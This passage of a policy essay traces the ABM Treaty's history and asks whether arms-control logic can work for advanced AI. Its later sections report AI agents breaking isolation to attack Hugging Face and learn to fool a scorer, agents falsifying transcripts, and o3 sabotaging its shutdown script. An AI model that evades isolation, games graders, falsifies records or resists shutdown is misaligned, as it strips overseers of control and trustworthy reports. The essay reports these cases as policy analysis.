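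Soviet leaders accepted vulnerability as a fact. Yuri Mozzhorin, who directed the leading missile research institute, told the Defense Ministry's scientific council in June 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In 1972, the year of the treaty, officers showed Brezhnev the results of a simulated American attack that would have killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. They asked him to press a button to retaliate. Danilevich remembered Brezhnev turning pale and asking Grechko, the defense minister, several times whether it was definitely an exercise.

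Some experts doubted that the Soviet Union could retaliate effectively. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed a scientific committee of the missile forces, calculated that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full American attack. The missile forces' own institute estimated 10 percent. With the 1,530 ICBMs of 1972, that would mean about 31 or 153 missiles. A hundred American interceptors would have made little difference against the whole Soviet force, but they could have mattered a great deal against 31 single-warhead missiles. Anyone who believed Kalashnikov's figure had a strong reason to want limits on American defenses, even if they did not think vulnerability was good for both countries.

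### From preemption toward retaliation

Soviet war plans moved partway toward McNamara's theory. According to Danilevich, crews in the 1960s needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach its warhead. An American strike would have arrived first, so Soviet doctrine called for preemption, or hitting an enemy that was preparing to launch. By the mid-1970s crews could launch in about a minute, and harder silos gave some missiles a chance of surviving an attack.

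The main decision came at a Defense Council meeting near Yalta in July 1969, four months before SALT opened. The council had to choose between two new ICBMs. Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued for deterrence, saying the Soviet Union needed to be able to strike back after an attack. The council adopted his position on doctrine but avoided choosing between the missiles by ordering both. Grechko disliked the decision. When an official came to his country house for his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for hours.

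This is the best interview evidence that Soviet thinking changed, because the government paid for harder silos and better communications instead of more missiles. But the political leaders renounced preemption only around 1980 or 1981, and the military never entirely gave it up. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines that preemption had remained the basic Soviet posture because knowledgeable people did not trust the missiles and communications to survive an attack. He may have been describing what officers expected to do in a crisis rather than official policy. During the Cold War, some Western scholars, including David Holloway, a historian of Soviet nuclear policy, thought Moscow had stopped seeking superiority but was still preparing to fight a nuclear war.

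Keldysh may also have been important to the decision on missile defense. Georgy Kornienko, a former first deputy foreign minister, credited him with stopping, almost single-handedly, Soviet plans to compete with the United States in building a large ABM system. In a memoir that Hines cites, Kornienko wrote that Brezhnev accepted whatever Keldysh told him on such subjects and never understood them himself. If so, Brezhnev may have had no opinion of his own about mutual vulnerability. That would strengthen the case that Soviet scientists influenced the treaty, though it does not show that Americans had persuaded Keldysh.

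### How far to trust the interviews

These are recollections, most of them more than twenty years old, and they sometimes contradict each other. General Varfolomei Korobushin said that an automatic launch system called Dead Hand was in service. Surikov, who said he had helped design it, told Hines that the military had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Kataev, a party official who oversaw the arms industry, insisted that the Americans had begun work on the MX missile in the 1960s, about a decade before they actually did.

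The choice of sources matters even more. Hines mostly interviewed people who had planned for nuclear war or built the weapons. Garthoff relied more on published Soviet writing and on his conversations with Soviet diplomats, with whom he had drafted treaty text, and he concluded that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. Both men may have reported accurately what they heard, since the diplomats' job was to reach an agreement with the Americans and the generals' was to fight if deterrence failed.

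Danilevich and Tsygichko said that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, which seems to count against any acceptance of mutual vulnerability. The size of the Soviet arsenal is a poor guide to what leaders believed, however, because the interviews also indicate that much of the buildup came from factories that wanted steady work. Kataev recalled a factory director asking Dmitry Ustinov, Grechko's successor, to take a few dozen missiles that the army did not need. When Ustinov hesitated, the director asked how he would otherwise feed the workers. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not convinced that industry had this much influence.

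### Soviet missile defense after the treaty

The treaty allowed research and a defense of Moscow, and the Soviet Union pursued both. In 1978 the government approved A-135, a replacement for the Moscow system, along with a more ambitious successor. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses internal Soviet documents to show that the leadership approved a large research program in July 1985. The program was meant to create the technical base for a multilayered defense by 1995, in case the country decided to build one.

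| System | Purpose | Plan in 1985 | Would the treaty have allowed deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defend the Moscow region | Ready for tests in 1987 | Yes |
| A-235 | Defend the main administrative centers and military sites | Draft design by 1988 | Not beyond the Moscow site |
| S-550 | Defend especially important sites with movable equipment | Flight tests in 1990, deployment in 1992 | No, if mobile or away from Moscow |
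| Sambo | Destroy warheads with metal rods just above missile silos | Prototype in 1987, tests in 1989 | Not at missile fields away from Moscow |

Leaders who thought defenses were dangerous whichever side built them would have had little reason to order S-550 or A-235. The plans look more like insurance against American withdrawal from the treaty and an opportunity for Soviet industry. Podvig finds that many of the projects predated Reagan's program and that design bureaus used the American threat to win money for them. The leadership did not commit to deploying any of the new systems.

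The Krasnoyarsk radar did violate the treaty, because the Soviet Union built this early-warning radar deep in Siberia instead of on the country's edge, as the treaty required. The United States accused the Soviet Union of the violation in 1983. Moscow denied it for years and made counteraccusations, until Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted it in 1989 and the government agreed to dismantle the radar. One radar did not amount to a national missile defense, and the Soviet Union never deployed the interceptors for one. But the episode does show that Soviet officials were willing to break an inconvenient rule and lie about it.

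### The fight over Reagan's program

In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program meant to lead to a defense of the whole United States, partly from space. Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, replied that it would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate and so give the Americans the means to strike first. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, wrote to Reagan in 1984 that large ABM systems contradicted the goal of "strategic stability". Both Soviet leaders were making McNamara's case against missile defense to an American president, less than two decades after Kosygin had called defenses a way to prevent the annihilation of people.

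*Negotiating Primacy*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, finds that Moscow did not describe its arms control policy in terms of strategic stability during SALT and preferred the slogan "equality and equal security". It began using the term actively in 1983, as part of its campaign against SDI. The article traces the Soviet position on missile defense to two older conclusions, that a national defense was technically impossible and that Soviet missiles were vulnerable to an American first strike. Both conclusions were about Soviet security and did not depend on any wish to preserve the American ability to retaliate.

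The Soviet military's plans to counter SDI are better evidence than the speeches. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defense, and the Defense Council received the proposals in July 1987. Engineers suggested faster-burning rockets, new decoys, and missiles that would rotate in flight to spread the heat from a laser. They also studied giving the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that a defender would face eight targets instead of one. Podvig notes that most of these measures used proven technology and cost relatively little.

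The Soviet response was very close to what McNamara had predicted at Glassboro. The leadership planned to offset an American defense with offensive weapons and gave up its costlier ambition to match SDI. It dropped its most provocative project, a laser weapon for use in space against satellites. Officials canceled the weapons-related experiments on a test spacecraft in February 1987, and work on its successor had stopped by September. Soviet leaders' confidence that countermeasures could beat a defense cheaply also gave them less need for a treaty's protection, so they became less insistent on new limits. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, dates the end of Moscow's demand that an ABM agreement precede cuts in offensive missiles to September 1987, while *Negotiating Primacy* puts the formal concession two years later.

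On balance, Soviet leaders came to accept McNamara's prediction and planned accordingly, but the evidence that they shared his judgment is much weaker. They lived with mutual vulnerability because they saw no way out of it, and they continued to fund work on missile defense in the hope of finding one.

### Did Washington believe it?

American leaders were no more willing to accept mutual vulnerability than Soviet leaders were. Some officials did want both sides to remain vulnerable, including Gerard Smith, who led the SALT delegation, and Secretary of State William Rogers. But Kissinger had doubted in 1969 that a ban on ABM systems was in the American interest, and Nixon was privately skeptical too. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Nixon never mentioned strategic stability in his speeches about SALT.

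The 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs, which favored the United States. By 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75 percent of its long-range warheads on ICBMs, mostly in fixed silos. The United States had 24 percent on ICBMs and half on submarines, which were much harder to find. Yet American officials invoked "stability" mainly to criticize large Soviet missiles. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

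The pattern continued in the talks that led to START, the 1991 treaty reducing long-range weapons. The United States pressed for cuts in heavy Soviet ICBMs while protecting its own cruise missiles and submarine missiles. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but it counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could carry. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that the United States would be able to deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

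In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) explains why the United States kept seeking an advantage even as it negotiated limits. Washington used arms control to manage other dangers, including the spread of nuclear weapons and the dispute over Germany. It also had to convince allies that it would defend them, and new American weapons helped it do so. In 1985 Schelling, whose theory had inspired many arms controllers, complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because it ignored accuracy and other technical advances, but on Cameron's account stability had never been its only purpose.

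Some officials in Washington may have accepted the case against missile defense even as they sought an advantage, since a government can think a defense race wasteful and still want better missiles than its rival. But Reagan openly rejected McNamara's judgment in his 1983 speech, which called for replacing stability based on the threat of retaliation with stability based on defense. His administration still applied McNamara's prediction to Soviet defenses. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, reported to him in 1985 that even a probable Soviet national defense would force the United States to add offensive weapons.

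### How the treaty ended

Reagan stayed in the treaty but tried to loosen it. In 1985 his officials announced a "broad" interpretation under which the United States could develop and test space-based defenses that used new physical principles. The Senate objected, mainly because it had approved the treaty on a narrower understanding and did not want presidents reinterpreting treaties on their own. Podvig thinks that without the Senate's opposition, the Soviet Union would have had serious trouble holding Washington to the narrow reading.

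Leaders in Moscow then wavered. On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss non-nuclear missile defenses, the first time a Soviet leader had agreed to talk about a system that would violate the treaty. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, proposed a global defense that Russia and the United States would build and run together. That June he and President George H. W. Bush signed a statement that mentioned possible changes to existing treaties. Podvig attributes the shift to Russia's wish for a partnership with Washington and to weapons designers' hopes of American contracts. It was not prompted by any new discovery about decoys.

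The enthusiasm had faded by 1995, when Yeltsin told the Russian parliament that further missile cuts depended on keeping the ABM Treaty as signed in 1972. By then the two governments were arguing over how to distinguish permitted defenses against shorter-range missiles from the defenses the treaty banned. In 1993, a Pentagon review had found that testing THAAD, a new American system, would violate the treaty as then interpreted. The United States declared the system compliant in January 1995, while talks were still under way, and began testing it that April. A 1997 agreement set rules for slower interceptors but left the harder question of faster ones unresolved.

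On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with MIRVs.

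Russia reacted to the American withdrawal more slowly than McNamara's prediction of an arms race might suggest. The two presidents had just agreed to further cuts in deployed warheads, and the United States built a small system, with 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California by 2017. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defenses and described them as a response to the withdrawal. One was Avangard, a warhead that glides and maneuvers on its way down. Soviet designers had added a similar project to their plans for countering SDI in 1987.

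The United States has since returned to the idea of defending its whole territory. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a national missile defense, soon named Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in space. In May he estimated its cost at $175 billion. The ABM Treaty would have forbidden such a system. China and Russia jointly called the plan destabilizing. New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

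### How long the persuasion lasted

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, although both governments that signed it changed their views on missile defense during that time. An American president publicly rejected mutual vulnerability ten years and ten months after the signing. Moscow first said it would discuss a defense prohibited by the treaty nineteen years and four months after the signing, but reversed its position within four years.

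In Washington, the Senate, the cost of the alternatives, and the failure of SDI's engineers to produce anything ready to deploy preserved the treaty after 1983. In Moscow, fear of American technology had much the same effect. Keldysh died in 1978 and Brezhnev in 1982, before Reagan challenged the treaty, but their successors had the same reason to want it. Russian interest in the treaty weakened when the United States seemed to be a partner, then revived once it seemed to be a rival.

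Leaders therefore seem to have stayed persuaded longest when an argument matched a continuing interest. The prediction that defenses provoke more missiles remained accepted in both capitals because each government's planners had to deal with the other's weapons. Fewer people were committed to the view that a country should leave itself undefended, and it was open to challenge from each new leader who thought technology might make defense possible.

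## Does the case for limiting missile defense carry over to advanced AI?

An agreement to limit advanced AI would last only if American and Chinese leaders continued to have reasons to keep it, as Soviet and American leaders did with the ABM Treaty for most of its thirty years. They would have to accept a claim much like McNamara's, that an advance that seems to protect or enrich one country can make both less safe.

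In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to the model so they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the news is unlikely to have reassured Beijing. A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and for some months the United States had such a model and China did not. In May Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" in the most advanced AI.

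A repair to widely used software protects anyone who installs it, including people in China, whereas the interceptors around Moscow protected only that city. But Chinese leaders still had to trust that Americans would use the model only for repairs, much as Johnson's government asked Soviet leaders to trust that Sentinel was meant for China.

People who want limits on AI make two arguments about shared danger. The rivalry argument is that a government that fears being disarmed or dominated by a rival with advanced AI may act before that can happen. The control argument is that nobody can control what companies and governments are building. The rivalry argument closely resembles the crisis argument about missile defense, but the control argument has no real counterpart in 1972, because nobody then feared that the interceptors around Moscow would attack the city.

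### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known version of the rivalry argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs an AI safety organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI. They write about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

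Suppose one state is close to building a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it may gain weapons its rivals cannot counter, and if it loses control, the rivals will suffer along with everyone else. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project, and they could do so through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, or bombing the data centers. A state that understands this should not expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so it should not make one. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

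Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a superintelligence could produce, among other weapons, a missile defense that works, which would protect its owner from retaliation. They also use the ABM Treaty as a model for keeping MAIM stable. In their scheme, the AI counterpart of a missile defense is a data center hardened so well that rivals can no longer sabotage it.

MAIM relies more on a government's judgment than nuclear deterrence does. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation only has to act after an attack, which would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack in peacetime because it believed a rival was close to building something nobody had built before, and it could easily be wrong. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or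 in the ambiguous period before anyone has built AI that matches humans in every area. A policy of preventive sabotage would make that ambiguity more dangerous.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which the article calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and his coauthors could reply that this is why states should not harden their data centers. But every company already has good reasons to protect its own from criminals and spies, and most of those protections would also hinder a foreign saboteur.

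Other strategists take the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, and say they were inspired by developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Cold War strategists generally thought that protecting missiles made a first strike less tempting and that protecting cities made it more tempting, so their reasoning could support either side. A hardened data center could have either effect. It resembles a missile silo if it mainly keeps ordinary AI services running, since a rival would gain little by attacking it, but it is more like a defended city if it protects an attempt to gain dominance. A rival may not be able to tell from outside which purpose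 it serves.

MAIM also depends on openness. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may need early agreements against secret projects before threats of sabotage can work, since a state cannot deter a project it does not know about. MAIM relies on mutual vulnerability, as the ABM Treaty did, but it lacks the treaty's limits on what each side can build. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time essay promoting MAIM, urges the United States to expand its chip industry.

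### When the builders lose control

The control argument has more evidence behind it than it did a year or two ago. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could break into software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board nobody had approved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an evaluation group that sent investigators to OpenAI afterward. About 700 of those agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their work so they could fool it. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

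The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

The Hugging Face attack shows that a leading company can lose control of its own systems for several days. It is weaker evidence that nobody will be able to control more advanced ones. OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking, flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and better isolation might have stopped the agents.

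Still, the control argument has an advantage over McNamara's, because Chinese and American leaders can ask their own engineers whether AI systems behave as intended. Kosygin had to hear about the dangers of missile defense from a rival whose motives he doubted. But unlike Aurora, an AI system that sometimes misbehaves may do most of its job very well, so its owner has less reason to give it up.

People can also accept that AI is hard to control and still oppose an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but they want the United States to develop it as fast as possible because they expect China to break any treaty.

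Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from a similar fear and have drafted a treaty under which both countries would stop. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They admit that stopping would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that neither government currently has the will to sign the treaty. They disagree with Dodge and Hochberg mainly about whether the United States could know that China was complying.

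### How AI differs from missile defense

| | Missile defense around 1972 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Not against a large attack with decoys or MIRVs | Yes, for a wide and growing range of tasks |
| Commercial value | None | Very large |
| Who builds it? | Government programs and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
| What could a cap count? | Sites, interceptors and radar power | Chips, or the computation used in training |
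| What can outsiders see? | Launchers and large radars | Large data centers, but not what the chips inside are doing |
| What would a violator still need? | Radars that take years to build | Possibly only the chips it already has |

The most important difference from missile defense is that AI works, so limiting it would mean giving up medical research, software and military tools that people have good reason to expect. Soviet leaders, by contrast, gave up a national missile defense they could not have built.

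Companies are also betting on continued progress, with four of them investing $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years, according to Niall Ferguson. He calculates that a 10 percent return on $9 trillion would require $900 billion in profit and about $2.7 trillion in revenue every year. Soviet missile designers lobbied for their projects too, but the government was their only customer and could stop the work by ceasing to pay. An American president who wanted to cap AI would have to restrain companies that earn money from other customers and can spend some of it on politics. One political committee opposed to AI rules raised more than $125 million in a year.

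Private control also makes an agreement harder to negotiate, because the diplomats do not direct the work they are discussing, whereas Brezhnev could order construction of the missile defenses around Moscow to stop. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) note in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

### What a treaty could count

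The ABM Treaty limited things that each side could count or measure instead of trying to define a dangerous defense, and an AI treaty would have to do the same. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a direct ban on dangerous AI "currently intractable" because people understand the dangers too poorly to write one. They propose checking instead that nobody is using AI chips for very large training runs. Training is the process that gives a model its abilities, and developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

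Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require government approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The cap is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the permitted computation.

A cap on computation becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 100 chips a little over four years from now. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

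The draft treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. Its supporters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the rest. Such a ban would go far beyond the ABM Treaty, which allowed laboratory research.

### What inspectors and satellites could see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into tracking new chips, watching how known chips are used, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that most attention goes to watching known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

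New chips are the easiest part of AI to limit. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their circuits. Chip factories are the closest thing in AI to the large radars limited by the 1972 ABM Treaty. They are few, large and slow to build, so a country could not easily replace them in secret.

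Finding existing chips is harder. The standard unit is Nvidia's H100 chip. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. In one test, satellite images were enough to identify every data center above 10 megawatts but none of the four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

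Whether satellites could enforce a cap depends on how strict it is. The table below assumes that an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

| Cap on training operations | H100s needed to reach it in about eight months | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | No |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Usually, if nobody is hiding it |
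| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | Very likely, since concealment would be difficult |

Four of the eight proposals specify a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Governments could monitor compliance with the loosest cap partly by satellite, as they did with the ABM Treaty. To enforce the strictest, they would have to be able to find a single container of chips. This is why Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. At the assumed speed, 16 of these chips would take about four years to reach the cap Scher and colleagues propose.

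Ownership records help but leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If each of these matched an H100, about 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about eight months. However, the 10,000-chip figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. More seriously, the analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

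Observers can see a data center and still miss a violation, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. American analysts had a similar problem with the Tallinn network, whose purpose they disputed. Researchers propose to determine how the chips are being used through on-site inspections, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If these left too much doubt, the inspectors could have the chips switched off.

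The ABM Treaty needed no inspectors. Inspections would put more at risk at an AI company than at a radar base, because the company's models and methods are commercially valuable. The OpenAI investigation also shows how hard inspection could be even when the company cooperates. METR's team had more than a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents it described as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. Inspectors checking for banned training could rely more on power use and less on such records, but they would be dealing with a rival government rather than a cooperating company.

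Some writers think all of this is hopeless. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, calls reliable verification nearly impossible because people can easily hide or falsify software and training data. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count. They consider it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. (They also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their article containing this argument.)

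These objections are strong against a treaty that tries to control software or how people use it, but weaker against one that limits chips. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on chips, including those already sold, to keep them from China. To enforce such controls, the United States would have to know where a great many chips are, which is also much of what a treaty would require. Dodge and Hochberg are right that some chips get past the current controls. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Smugglers who can get a few thousand chips past export controls could also get them past a treaty.

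The two cases also differ in how quickly a country could exceed the limits. A country that broke the ABM Treaty would have needed years to build radars, which gave the other side time to respond. Data centers would remain after a country left an AI agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that it might then move toward superintelligence quickly. They also concede that scrapping existing chips and factories could stretch the delay to a decade or more, but they chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI.

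### The hope of a decisive lead

Even if verification worked well enough, a leader might refuse to sign because winning the race looked better than stopping it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the nuclear comparison fails here because everyone shares the risk of catastrophe but only the winner gets the prize, so states will race even when they think disaster is likely.

This depends heavily on what leaders believe. Suppose a government expects its rival to hold back, and thinks that racing alone carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of dominance. On average, it gains by racing if the benefit of dominance is more than one ninth of the harm from a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, the benefit has to exceed the harm. A government that expects its rival to race regardless has even less reason to stop, because it would still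 face the risk of a catastrophe caused by the rival and might also lose the race.

So a leader could come to favor limits by deciding that the risk is higher or that winning is worth less. The control argument is about the risk, while Frelinger and Mueller address the value of winning. They blame much of the danger on the expectation that the first country to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Another RAND paper argues that a country that loses that race could still pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding AI accidents and disruption. If leaders believed this, the race would look more like the competition in missile defense, in which one side's advantage prompted a response and did not last.

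Niall Ferguson thinks the comparison with the 1970s supports an agreement now. He writes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but that China should want to negotiate because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1967, and it chose to build more missiles, though it could expect to catch up within a few years. If American chip controls keep China from catching up, a freeze might appeal to Beijing more than it did to Moscow.

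Dodge and Hochberg agree that China has an interest in limits, but see that as a reason for the United States to refuse them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) suggests why this objection is hard to overcome. It argues that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty promoted disarmament, stability and national advantage together. In 1972 each government could point to something it had gained. An AI treaty would offer China relief from American superiority, but an American president would gain much less from it unless convinced that the lead would soon disappear or that American companies could not control what they were building.

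## Could the American and Chinese governments be persuaded in time?

Even if American and Chinese leaders came to want limits on AI, they might do so too late. Eight years and four months passed between the first American approach to the Soviet Union on missile defense and the ABM Treaty. But much of that time was spent waiting for a new president to settle in or for more Soviet missiles to enter service, so the total is a poor guide to how fast other governments could move, and the lengths of the separate stages are more useful.

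### Where the Soviet years went

| Stage | Dates | Duration | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approach to internal review | January 1964 to about January 1966 | about 2 years | Scattered American appeals that nobody in Moscow had to answer |
| Review to a firm agreement to negotiate | to July 1968 | about 2 years 6 months | Vietnam, the Middle East and the American lead in missiles |
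| Agreement to first meeting | to November 1969 | 1 year 4 months | The invasion of Czechoslovakia and a new American president |
| First meeting to treaty | to May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | A deadlock over offensive weapons |

The first stage looks the easiest to shorten. Once Gromyko saw a proposal for a study of missile defense, he approved it almost overnight. Getting to that point had taken two years because no Soviet official had the job of thinking about the subject. A government that already has people working on AI risk could skip most of this stage, and China's seems to have them. In April 2025 the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party held a study session on AI, where Xi Jinping, the party leader and president, called both its opportunities and its risks unprecedented.

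During the second stage, the Soviets were partly waiting to build more missiles, and better arguments would not have sped up production. Still, Moscow did not insist on catching up first, since it agreed to negotiate when it had only 57 percent as many missiles as the United States.

Outside events account for about thirteen of the sixteen months in the third stage. A similar interruption occurred in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, begun eight months earlier, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. More interruptions could come from the Chinese Communist Party's next congress in 2027, Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028, and the inauguration of a new American president a year later.

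In the last stage, the Soviets took five months to show interest in defending only the capitals. The two sides then spent about thirteen months deadlocked over offensive weapons and another twelve writing the treaty. The deadlock is the obvious part to cut, but it was over which weapons to include, and AI negotiators would have to settle the same kind of question about chips, research and military uses.

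### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to hold such talks. As at Glassboro, the two sides wanted to discuss different subjects. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on AI technology. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

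Biden and Xi did make one commitment. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement came about six months after Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China in May to make such a pledge. It required very little of either government, because neither had announced any plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons and neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

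The next written agreement came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two sides would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

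The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has almost the same terms but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Trump prefers this name and that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so the two governments may not share a name for what they are discussing.

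The two governments also have not defined an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Just before the November summit, public statements still did not establish who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, expects the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models too, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

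Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used "minimum" instead of "joint". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how that would work.

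The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It mentions no guardrails or military agreement.

| Subject | Date | How the public knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Written accounts from both governments |
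| An AI dialogue and an incident channel | September 2026 | Written lists from both governments |
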